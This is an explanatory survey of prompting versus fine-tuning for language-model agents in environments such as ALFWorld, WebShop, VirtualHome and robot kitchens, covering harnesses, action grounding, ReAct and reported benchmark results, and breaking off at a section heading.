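# Controlling language-model agents in interactive environments: prompting versus fine-tuning

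## Two ways to change what an agent does

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, and it can then produce text by drawing one token after another. In a language-model agent, a program gives the model a description of a situation, treats part of the model's output as a command, and carries out that command. The situation can be a text adventure, a simulated kitchen, a website or a robot's workspace.

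We can change an agent's behavior by prompting, which changes the text that goes into the model, or by fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training. Until 2022, nearly everyone who built agents for text environments trained them, and it came as a surprise that a page of well-chosen text could sometimes replace that training. Researchers have compared the two methods since then, though the terms of the comparison have changed considerably.

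### The loop

The environment is whatever the agent acts on. In the notation of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the agent receives an observation o_t at step t and takes an action a_t, after which the environment returns a new observation. The agent chooses each action based on its context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), which records its observations and actions so far. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (Micheli and Fleuret, 2021) also puts the goal at the front of the context, and the context of today's agents usually includes instructions, worked examples and notes as well. Here, "context" means everything the model receives when it chooses its next action. An episode is one attempt at a task, up to success, failure or a step limit, and a trajectory is the record of an episode.

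The task "put a clean mug on the desk" follows a goal template from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text-based simulated household built for training agents. Suppose the first observation lists a numbered desk, shelf, cabinet and sink basin, but no mug. The agent goes to shelf 1 and finds only books. It then goes to cabinet 1, which is closed, and opens it, and the new observation includes mug 1. The agent takes the mug, walks to the sink, issues the command "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1", walks to the desk and issues "put mug 1 on desk 1". The goal is now met, and the episode ends after eight actions.

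Even this small chore is difficult because the agent never sees the whole state of the room. The simulator keeps a complete list of facts (the mug is in the cabinet, the cabinet is closed), and each observation reveals a few of them. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. When the agent arrives at the desk, the observation describes only what is on the desk. The agent has to rely on earlier parts of its context to know that it is holding the mug and whether the mug is clean.

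The agent must also word its commands in a way the environment recognizes. ALFWorld has a command for cleaning but none for washing, so "wash the mug" produces the observation "Nothing happens". A correctly worded command that changes nothing produces the same observation, so the agent has to guess what went wrong. An admissible action is one that the environment will accept in its current state. Shridhar and colleagues limited training episodes to 50 steps, so an agent that keeps repeating a rejected command runs out of steps.

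### The policy, and where a builder can intervene

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. For a language model it is written π_θ(a | c), where a is the action, c the context and θ the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A language model can serve as a policy without any extra machinery, because an action is a string of text and the model already gives probabilities for strings. If an action consists of the tokens a^1 to a^m, then

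log π_θ(a | c) = Σ_j log π_θ(a^j | a^1, …, a^(j−1), c), with j running from 1 to m.

The catch is that the model spreads its probability over every possible string, while the environment accepts only a handful at any moment.

Suppose the agent in the mug task keeps writing "wash the mug". The builder can add a line to the prompt explaining that the verb is "clean", which changes c and leaves θ alone. Or the builder can train the model on recorded episodes in which "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1" comes at the right moment. This changes θ, so the same context yields different probabilities. Both methods make the admissible command more likely. The added line works only while it stays in the context, where it takes up room and adds some computation at every step. The trained model doesn't need the line, but it carries the change into every other task, wanted or not, and undoing the change means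 going back to an earlier copy of the weights.

Prompting has two basic forms, zero-shot and few-shot. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes a zero-shot prompt for ALFWorld that opens with "You are a home robot agent", lists ten skills such as "clean [object] with [object]", names the rooms, and requires a single skill in reply. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, called exemplars. For the mug task, an exemplar might be the full trajectory of an episode in which an agent rinsed a plate and put it on a shelf.

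The ability to pick up a task from such material is in-context learning. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) describes it as solving tasks from contextual information without gradient updates. Although this is called learning, it leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in-context learning first appeared in models of around 100 billion parameters, and the required size has been shrinking since.

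Fine-tuning also has two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate recorded trajectories. In Micheli and Fleuret's version, training minimises

−Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | c_t)

over each demonstration, so the weights move towards giving the demonstrated action a high probability in the demonstrated context. Only the action tokens count towards this loss. The observations are there as input, and the model does not have to learn to predict them.

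In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model learns from its own episodes, called rollouts, rather than from recorded answers. The environment or a checking program returns a reward for each rollout, and the update makes actions from better-rewarded rollouts more likely. In the mug task, the reward is 1 if the clean mug ends up on the desk and 0 otherwise. This single final reward applies to all eight actions, including the wasted trip to the shelf.

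With either method, the model needs a harness, the software that connects it to its environment. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as an equation in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness. In the mug task, the harness assembles the goal and the earlier steps into a context, extracts the command from the model's reply, sends it to the simulator, appends the new observation and calls the model again. The model itself stores nothing between calls, so it cannot use anything from earlier steps that the harness leaves out of the context.

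The harness is therefore a powerful way to control c. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with the same weights, scored 0.0% on a variant of one puzzle game without a harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness, so a harness that helps greatly in one environment may not help in another.

### What "without weight updates" means now

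Papers on prompted agents often stress that the model's weights are frozen. In 2022, a frozen model had usually been trained to continue text, with little or no training as an agent. Today the term means only that nobody has updated the model for the environment at hand, and its developer may already have trained it at length to act in other environments.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) surveys technical reports on leading models, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and concludes that synthetic data forms the core of their RL training for agent tasks. To test whether such training transfers, DeepSeek ran RL on artificial agent tasks alone, starting from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports substantial gains on three agent benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training tasks closer to real work than these, with coding environments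 built from public software repositories and from the work sessions of employees and outside partners. DeepSeek preferred sessions that were complex or that the model had handled badly.

So when such a model does well in a new household game with a two-line prompt, the prompt explains only part of its success. The developer has already trained it to issue one command at a time, read the result and try something else. Developers also train models to use techniques that began in prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It began as a technique applied from outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

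Outsiders often cannot check whether a model is new to an environment. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its earlier grid puzzles, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. The term "zero-shot" in a benchmark table describes the prompt, so readers can infer very little from it about the model's earlier training. In practice, a builder compares using the model as delivered with training it further on the task.

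### Environments that recur

Six environments turn up again and again in this literature.

- VirtualHome, the subject of *VirtualHome* (2018), represents household activities as short programs, such as walking to the sofa and sitting down, which a simulated person then carries out.
- ALFWorld, the home of the mug task, turns household scenes into text games with six types of chore, and tests agents partly in rooms that are absent from the training set.
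- WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request and earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits.
- AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing code; *ProST* (2025) counts 457 programming interfaces and 750 tasks.
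- NetHack is a dungeon game that Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, packaged for RL research, and in which a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024).
- ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions, so that the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

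### How people built these agents before 2022

Researchers trained the agents, and the work was slow. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained a recurrent neural network on two games, using only the game's feedback as the training signal. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a generator of text games, so researchers could make as many as they needed and set the difficulty.

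The persistent obstacle was the number of possible commands. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) explains that a game accepts any sequence of characters but recognises only a tiny subset of these sequences, and only a fraction of that subset changes the game's state. Researchers therefore gave their agents what the survey calls handicaps, such as a list of the valid actions at every step or templates like "take … from …" with blanks to fill.

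In ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues first tried RL without such help, using an agent that had to compose its commands token by token. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10^44, and the agent made no meaningful progress. They then trained an agent called BUTLER to imitate a rule-based expert that supplied the correct actions. BUTLER solved 37% of the text games set in unfamiliar rooms.

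Language models were first used to assist trained agents. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on records of people playing text games and used it to propose a short list of commands, from which an RL agent picked. This raised the average game score by 69% over the previous best method. Micheli and Fleuret then used a language model as the agent itself. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which is small by present standards, on ALFWorld's 3,553 demonstrations, and it solved 95% of the games in unfamiliar rooms. With only 42 demonstrations, it solved 40%. Success rates were lower on WebShop, where agents trained on about a thousand human trajectories, with or without additional RL, succeeded on roughly 29% of requests, compared with about 59% for human experts.

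A competent agent needed hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, or a great many practice episodes, for each new environment. Micheli and Fleuret guessed at the end of their paper that language models might soon manage with a few demonstrations "for priming". By the end of 2022, Huang and colleagues had gotten frozen models to produce plausible household plans with one example in the prompt, and the ReAct prompts, with one or two exemplars, had beaten both BUTLER and the trained WebShop agents. The fine-tuned GPT-2 still scored higher than ReAct on ALFWorld, but the prompted agents surprised the field by how little task data they needed.

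### What a builder has to decide

Someone building an agent for the mug task, or for something with higher stakes, has several design questions to settle, and the early answers constrain the later ones. They need to decide how to describe the state of the room in text and how to turn the model's text into commands the simulator will accept. They also need to decide whether the prompt should contain rules, worked examples, or room for reasoning before each action. If a task runs to hundreds of steps, they have to choose what to keep in the context and what to drop. They also need to know whether an agent that fails can do better on a later attempt with the same weights.

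If prompting is not enough, the builder has to consider training, and where the trajectories or rewards will come from. With either method, the builder needs to know whether the agent will still work when a user says "rinse" instead of "clean" or when the kitchen has a different layout, and whether it will reliably obey a rule against opening a certain cabinet. The builder also needs to know how often the agent succeeds in all ten of ten attempts, and what to compare that figure with. The answers help determine whether to prompt, train, or combine the two.

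## Connecting the model to the environment

Before an agent can act, its harness has to put the state of the environment into a form the model can read, and then turn the model's reply into an action the environment will accept. The first step is easy in ALFWorld because the simulator already describes the room in sentences. A video game produces pixels and coordinates, and a robot produces camera images, so the builder has to choose what to report to the model. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) presents games such as Mario and Tetris to models as structured text. Its harness is allowed to calculate distances and timings from the current state, but not to run the simulator ahead to find future states, because that would do part of the game-playing for the model.

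Many current models accept images directly, but a description in words still seems to help them. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to control a robot arm and varied what the models received after each attempt. Success fell when the harness added a raw camera image to the program's printed output and error messages, but rose when a second model described in words what had changed in the images. Fu and colleagues suspect that developers rarely train models on code and pictures of physical tasks together. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle raw images better.

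### From free text to an admissible action

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate plans for household tasks. The plans read well, but the VirtualHome simulator could run very few of them. Some steps did not fit any command template ("I first walk to the bedroom"), some used words the simulator did not recognize, and some used the wrong verb, such as "open TV" for switching it on.

Their remedy leaves all weights frozen and uses two models. A planning model, GPT-3 or its code-writing relative Codex, proposes steps. A much smaller translation model turns a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The procedure runs as follows:

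1. From a set of demonstrations, the harness picks the one whose task name is closest in meaning to the new task, and puts it in the prompt ahead of the new task's name.
2. The planning model samples several short phrases for the next step.
3. The translation model embeds each phrase. It has already embedded every action the simulator allows.
4. The harness scores each allowed action a_e against the sampled phrases â: score(a_e) = max over â of [cos(f(â), f(a_e)) + β · P(â)].
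5. The harness adds the highest-scoring action to the plan and to the prompt, in place of the model's own phrase, and returns to step 2.

Here f is the embedding and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. P(â) is the mean log-probability per token that the planning model assigns to the phrase. It is never above zero, so it lowers the scores of unlikely phrases, and β sets by how much. The plan ends when it reaches a maximum length, when more than half the samples are empty, or when the best score falls below a threshold ε.

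Suppose the task is "watch TV", β is 0.3 and ε is 0.5. The numbers below are invented, and only two of the allowed actions appear.

| Sampled phrase | P(â) | β · P(â) | Cosine with "switch on television" | Score | Cosine with "open fridge" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open the TV" | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| "turn on the TV" | −0.6 | −0.18 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

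"Switch on television" is chosen with a score of 0.74, against 0.60 for "open fridge". The planning model assigned "open the TV" a higher probability, but the other phrase is close enough to a real command to score higher overall. If the samples had been about paying for a pizza, every score might have fallen below 0.5, which would have ended the plan.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 88 held-out tasks and kept another 204 as demonstrations. VirtualHome's 42 basic actions, combined with the objects they can apply to, gave 47,522 possible steps. They counted a plan as executable if the simulator could parse it and each step met its preconditions (for example, the agent must open the fridge before taking out the milk), and they averaged executability over seven simulated homes. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a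 smaller GPT-3 on the demonstrations.

| System | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, prompt only | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 175B, with translation | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Codex 12B, prompt only | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex 12B, with translation | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3 13B, prompt only | 25.87% | 49.44% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned | 66.07% | 64.92% |
| Plans written by people | 100.00% | 70.05% |

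Translation made plans far more executable but less correct. The translation model struggled with compound steps, such as brushing teeth with both a toothbrush and toothpaste. Some plans also stopped too early because VirtualHome had no action close enough to what the task needed. The same limit affected human-written plans, which had to use the same actions.

Fine-tuning improved both executability and judged correctness. The fine-tuned 13B model performed about as well as the translated 175B model, which is more than ten times its size. Their judged correctness differed by about one point, well within the error of either figure. Codex 12B with translation is a fairer comparison for size, though it is a different model. More of its plans were executable, but people judged the fine-tuned model's plans correct more often.

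All three parts of the procedure improved executability. With GPT-3 175B, it dropped from 73% to 36% without the translation step, to 40% when the harness translated the plan only after the model had finished it, and to 61% when the prompt always used the same example.

The model also wrote these plans without receiving any observations, so it could not know whether the fridge was already open or had any milk in it. The score compares only wording, so it does not depend on the actual room either.

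### Adding what is possible right now

SayCan, the system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built for a wheeled robot with one arm, brings the room into the score. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model does not write free text at all. The harness asks it how probable each description is as the next step, and multiplies that by an estimate of whether the skill would work from where the robot now stands:

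score(skill) = p(description | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state, description)

Multiplying the model's probability for a skill by the skill's chance of success makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing to the task. For a spilled drink, the model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no sponge in view, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are then 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

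The second factor comes from a value function that Ahn and colleagues trained with RL. In this setting, it predicts the probability that a skill will succeed given the camera image. They trained most of the skills by imitating recorded demonstrations. So the planner was prompted, but it relied on a good deal of robot training.

With the 540-billion-parameter PaLM as its language model, SayCan chose a valid sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the feasibility estimate, planning success in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. A version close to Huang and colleagues' method, which let the model write freely and then matched each step to the nearest skill, planned 74% correctly. The gap between SayCan and this version was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the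 robot and the room, where SayCan planned 64% correctly and the free-writing version 36%. When the robot's policy received the full instruction directly, without the language model, it completed none of the 101.

SayCan had little information to act on when a skill failed halfway. Its successor, Inner Monologue, addressed this by adding reports of success or failure to the prompt. Each new skill also needed its own training. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, the planner used them correctly in all 21 test requests, but the robot completed only a third of the requests.

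### Programs as actions

A fixed list of skills has no entry for "a bit to the left" unless somebody has trained one. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, let the model write a short Python program instead. The prompt holds import statements, which show the functions available, and a few instructions written as comments with the matching code underneath. Given a new comment, the model writes new code. In that style, a request to move a mug might produce:

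```
# nudge the mug left until it is level with the plate
while get_pos("mug")[0] > get_pos("plate")[0]:
    put_first_on_second("mug", get_pos("mug") - [0.05, 0])
```

A program can loop, measure and calculate, so one reply from the model can cover many movements and respond to camera input along the way. If the model's code calls a function that does not exist, the harness prompts the model to write that function too. Before running any code, the harness rejects it if it imports modules or calls Python's built-in functions for executing text as code.

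Liang and colleagues compared this with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, on simulated tasks with colored blocks and bowls. The prompt contained one worked example per task. On familiar multi-step tasks, the prompted programs succeeded 97% of the time and CLIPort 79%. On familiar tasks that required precise placement, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. When both the instructions and the objects or places in them were new, the programs scored 80% on multi-step tasks and 62% on placement tasks, while CLIPort scored about zero on both.

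The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of prompting, because the programs called an object detector and a pick-and-place routine that other people had supplied. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models while replacing such routines with the basic functions that robot programmers use. Success fell steadily as more were replaced, and no model matched, on a single attempt, programs that experienced people had written and debugged. Several rounds of feedback recovered much of the loss. With feedback, a library of reusable functions and several models drafting code in parallel, their training-free agent matched or beat the human programs on four of seven tasks.

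Training also works through this interface. Fu and colleagues used RL to train a small 7-billion-parameter coding model entirely in simulation, and its success rate at stacking cubes on a real robot rose from 12% to 76%. The model learned to combine functions that are available both in simulation and on the robot, so it did not have to adapt to real camera images.

### Lists of valid actions and tool calls

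For most agents in text environments, the harness now prompts the model to write its action in a fixed format, and a parser reads it. This is simpler than using embeddings or programs. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common formats. One uses a different pair of markers for each kind of action. The other puts one pair of markers around a small structured record that names a tool and its arguments. In the mug task, such a record might name the tool "clean" and the arguments "mug 1" and "sinkbasin 1". The parser can catch a missing argument before anything reaches the simulator.

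The harness can also list the actions that are valid at each step. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), the prompt requires a text-game agent to copy one action exactly from the current list and state how confident it is in the choice. Such a list gives the agent the exact wording and makes the task easier by revealing information about the state. For example, if "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1" is listed, the agent must be holding the mug at the sink. However, agents trained with these lists can struggle in environments that do not provide them. Lists are also impractical when there are tens of thousands of options or when an action includes free text, such as a search query.

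A model given a list of actions may still choose one that is not on it. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) used an ALFWorld prompt with a new list every turn. In its held-out test episodes, only 0.5% of replies broke the format, but 11.8% were properly formatted actions that were not on the list. One way to prevent this is to have the model score the listed options, as SayCan did. The "decision models" that Pan and colleagues tested also score each option rather than writing an action.

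A well-formed tool call can still fail if the environment is in the wrong state. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents had separate tools for inspecting and changing a simulated world, and an episode ended if an agent tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. Most failed episodes ended this way. The agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, and those given a memory of past mistakes or a second model as critic did no better than those with a plain ReAct prompt. The rule is harsher than ALFWorld's, where a bad command uses up only a step, but it is closer to situations where an agent's action can't be undone, such as sending a payment or dropping a glass.

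### Prompted planners over trained controllers

Robotics developers have mostly settled on a two-level design like SayCan's. The lower level, the controller, is now usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network trained to turn camera images and a short command directly into movements. The upper level, the planner, is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It breaks the user's request into these short commands. For a request I, observation o, command l and movement a, the planner supplies π(l | o, I) and the controller supplies π(a | o, l). The controller works on one command for several seconds, until a rule returns control to the planner.

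*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) kept the controller fixed to measure what the planner adds. On long simulated tasks with a two-armed robot, the controller alone succeeded in 25% of trials. A basic planner raised that to 41%, and a carefully designed one to 67%. On short tasks, the basic planner made no difference. Some of the best simulated results relied on information that only a simulator has, such as which objects are touching, so the team repeated the test on a real robot without that information, asking it to put fruit on plates of the matching color. The carefully designed planner placed 12 of 15 pieces correctly, the basic planner 9, and the controller alone 3.

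The planner's size hardly mattered in these tests, but letting it reason before answering helped on every kind of task. Returning control to the planner when a detector signaled that the command was complete also helped. Asking the planner to predict how long each command would take worked worst.

The controller's training strongly affected results, and more training sometimes made them worse. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one VLA model, π0.5, on a single instruction and found that it became less responsive to others. The whole system's success rate fell from 73% to 32%. A prompted planner can steer a controller only if the controller responds to varied wording, and narrow fine-tuning can weaken that ability.

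*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) identifies a related weakness in many designs. The controller sees the images and the original request as well as the plan, so nothing in its training forces it to follow the plan. Some systems fine-tune the planner instead of only prompting it. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), for example, fine-tunes its planner on annotated videos of robots to produce commands in the form the controller expects.

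Google sells the two levels as separate models. It released the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as a large advance in understanding video and directing tools. *Google发布Gemini Robotics ER 2预览版，开放具身推理模型API*, from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026), explains that the model plans, calls tools and judges progress but sends no motor commands, and that the preview version still has delays and spatial errors. VLA models produce the movements, and Google trains them on human teleoperation, video and simulation. According to *Google Gemini Robotics 2发布* (钟, 2026), AI models cannot yet carry out a broad range of complex robot tasks without this kind of specific training. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new VLA model with better dexterity and reliability.

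### When the environment does not wait

Everything so far assumes that the environment doesn't change while the model is generating a reply. This is true of ALFWorld and most websites, but not of traffic or falling objects. Pan and colleagues measured the effect by running 180 tasks in six types of game, both live and paused during each reply. In one live game of Snake, the agent chose a safe left turn, but its reply took 824 milliseconds and the game moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had moved one square further by the time it turned, and the turn killed it.

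One study compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per reply, with Jev, a decision model that took about half a second. When the games paused for the model to reply, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six game types. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. A benchmark that pauses for the model can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order for live use. Speed alone was not enough to play well, since no model averaged above 17 points.

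Pan and colleagues then used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games, so that its slowness did not delay play. It analyzed Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average on the test games rose to 24.19 with no change to its weights.

Alternatively, fast and slow thinking can run side by side. In AgileThinker, from *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), one process reasons at length while another acts quickly on whatever the first has written so far. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, argue that the model itself should learn when to think and when to act. They used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Frogger and Snake, measuring time in output tokens. In their tests, the game advanced every 400 tokens at the slowest setting and every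 50 at the fastest.

An agent trained in the ordinary way, on games that paused until it acted, lost at least 97% of its reward when the game speed rose from the slowest setting to the fastest. AgileThinker, built on that same agent, lost 60% on the tasks used in training. Schneider and colleagues made three changes. They trained the agent on games that continued while it reasoned, inserted each new observation into its context during that reasoning, and gradually increased the game speed during training. On the Snake tasks used in training, reward at the fastest setting rose from 0.02 to 0.55 with the first change alone and to 0.85 with all three. The reward of an agent trained to act without reasoning barely changed with game speed, but it was low at every setting.

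Separating a robot's planner from its controller gives some protection against slow replies, because the controller can keep moving the robot while the planner works. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* runs its planner so that a slow reply never holds up the control loop. The controller's current command can still go out of date, however. Hu and colleagues tested only static scenes, so their results don't show how well a planner copes when someone moves an object.

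## Writing the prompt: instructions, examples and reasoning

The builder has to write the fixed text that comes before the observations and actions. This text can contain instructions, examples or both, and can also prompt the model to write out some reasoning before it acts.

The ReAct prompt for ALFWorld, from 2022, relies almost entirely on exemplars. It opens with "Interact with a household to solve a task. Here are two examples," followed by two complete trajectories and the new task. The prompt doesn't list the commands, so the model has to learn from the exemplars how to word them and to search one place after another. *DeReAct* (2026) relies on instructions instead. Its prompt asks for one thought and one action per reply, tells the model not to plan several steps ahead, and describes the reply format with placeholders. *DeReAct* uses the same prompt for two very different benchmarks,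 GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software).

### Actions and thoughts

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, gives the model a second kind of output. Let A be the set of actions in the environment and L the set of all possible text. An ordinary agent chooses from A, and a ReAct agent chooses from

Â = A ∪ L.

Yao and colleagues call an output from L a thought. A thought does not affect the environment, so no new observation comes back (in ALFWorld, the harness just replies "OK"). The harness adds the thought to the context:

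c_(t+1) = (c_t, thought_t)

The model then samples its next action from π_θ(a | c_t, thought_t) rather than π_θ(a | c_t). The weights are the same, and the only difference is the added thought, which the model wrote itself. The thought can help because the right action often depends on facts scattered across a long context. If the latest thought is "The mug is clean. Next, I need to put it on the desk", the model can choose its next command from that thought alone.

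The mug task looks like this as an exemplar. Deleting the first column turns it into an exemplar without thoughts.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need to find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. A mug could be on the shelf or in the cabinet. I'll start with the shelf. | go to shelf 1 | You see two books. |
| | go to cabinet 1 | The cabinet is closed. |
| | open cabinet 1 | You see mug 1. |
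| Now I've found a mug. Next, I need to take it. | take mug 1 from cabinet 1 | You pick up mug 1. |
| Now I have the mug. Next, I need to clean it. | go to sinkbasin 1 | You see a sponge. |
| | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean mug 1. |
| The mug is clean. Next, I need to put it on the desk. | go to desk 1 | You see a lamp. |
| | put mug 1 on desk 1 | You put mug 1 on desk 1. |

Half of these actions have no thought before them. For long household tasks, Yao and colleagues wrote thoughts only where they seemed useful, and let the model choose when to produce its own. For question answering, they put a thought before every action.

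They made their action-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same trajectories, so any difference in results comes from the thoughts. In one game, the action-only agent went to a sink and kept trying to pick up a pepper shaker that wasn't there.

### ReAct against trained agents

The main tests used PaLM-540B, the model that SayCan used, with its weights frozen. For each of ALFWorld's six types of chore, Yao and colleagues added thoughts to three training trajectories. Each prompt contained an ordered pair of these, giving six possible prompts per type. The WebShop prompt had a single example.

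| Method | ALFWorld, 134 unseen games | WebShop, 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompt | 57% on average (worst 48%, best 71%) | 40.0% |
| Same prompt without thoughts | 45% (best of six) | 30.1% |
| Trained by imitation | 37% (BUTLER, best of eight runs) | 29.1% |
| Trained by imitation, then RL | – | 28.7% |
| Expert humans | – | 59.6% |

On ALFWorld, even the worst set of ReAct prompts beat BUTLER and the best set of action-only prompts. With GPT-3 in place of PaLM, ReAct solved 78% of the games. On WebShop, the action-only prompt matched the trained agents, and adding thoughts raised the success rate by ten points. Human experts still did far better than ReAct, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

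These numbers made prompting look better than training, but the comparison is uneven, mostly in ReAct's favor. ReAct's 71% comes from the prompts that did best on the test games, whereas Shridhar and colleagues picked BUTLER's best run by its score in training. A builder who writes one prompt should expect a result closer to 57%.

ReAct also had separate prompts for each type of chore, whereas BUTLER's 37% comes from a single policy that handled all six. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate BUTLER for each type, and those six agents together solved about 52% of the games, close to ReAct's average. Yao and colleagues put BUTLER's training at 100,000 expert trajectories per type, so prompting still needed far less task data.

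BUTLER had an advantage over ReAct because it used beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs, to find another wording when a command failed. ReAct always took the model's most probable output. Without beam search, BUTLER's success rate fell from 37% to 22%.

The prompted and trained agents also differed in size. BUTLER is a tiny network and, apart from its word embeddings, had to learn everything about kitchens from the game, whereas PaLM's training text covered kitchens at length. The trained WebShop agents used BERT and BART, two early language models, and Yao and colleagues, who created WebShop, gave the part that chose what to click only the current page. ReAct's advantage depended on model size too. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, it was the weakest of four prompting methods on a question-answering test, but fine-tuning made it the strongest.

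Micheli and Fleuret's fine-tuned GPT-2 was already available as a better baseline on ALFWorld. It reached 95% with 345 million parameters, less than a thousandth of PaLM's size. The ReAct paper mentions this result in a footnote but leaves it out of the comparison because the model was trained on all types of chore. The BUTLER model that scored 37%, which the paper does include, was also trained on all types.

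GPT-2 needed thousands of demonstrations for that, while ReAct needed only 18 annotated trajectories. But the version of GPT-2 trained on 42 demonstrations solved 60%, about the same as ReAct's average, after Micheli and Fleuret fine-tuned it further on its own successful episodes. The ReAct results therefore show that prompting can save a lot of task data, but not that it gives a better policy than fine-tuning.

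### Which thoughts help

Earlier the same year, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) had added a running commentary to a robot planner's prompt, most of it from outside the planner. The harness could report success or failure, which SayCan's did not, and could also list which objects were in view or which parts of the goal were complete. In some versions the planner could also ask a person a question.

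They tested this on simulated blocks and bowls, with random disturbances, against a CLIPort policy trained on the full instructions. One task, putting blocks into bowls of matching colors, was absent from both the prompt and CLIPort's training. The planner completed it 82% of the time and CLIPort never did. A version of the planner that received only a list of objects completed it 56% of the time, so progress reports helped considerably. On familiar tasks, CLIPort could outperform the planner if something told it when to stop. With that help, it put all the blocks in a named bowl 94% of the time, against 56% for the planner.

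Yao and colleagues tested whether commentary of this kind alone could explain ReAct's results. They rewrote the thoughts in their ALFWorld exemplars to only break down the current goal and name the current subgoal. The new thoughts no longer stated when a subgoal was complete, what came next, or where in a house an object was likely to be. The success rate averaged 48% and reached 53% with the best prompts, compared with 57% and 71% for full ReAct. Agents with the restricted thoughts often misjudged whether they had finished a subgoal, and many struggled to work out where to find objects.

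This suggests that common-sense guesses and progress tracking are useful, though the two averages are only nine points apart. On cleaning tasks, the restricted thoughts did better, averaging 59% against 39%. Inner Monologue's main contribution was to supply reports of what had happened, which ALFWorld already provides, so the experiment doesn't test Inner Monologue as a system.

The choice of exemplars made at least as much difference. All six ReAct prompts for a type of chore drew on the same three trajectories, yet overall success ranged from 48% to 71%. Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as robust to prompt selection, which is true of its lead over action-only prompts but not of its success rate. When each method gets its best prompt for each type of chore, ReAct solves 75% of the games and action-only prompting 63%, so the benefit of thoughts is 12 points, compared with 26 in the headline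 comparison.

### Are the examples doing the work?

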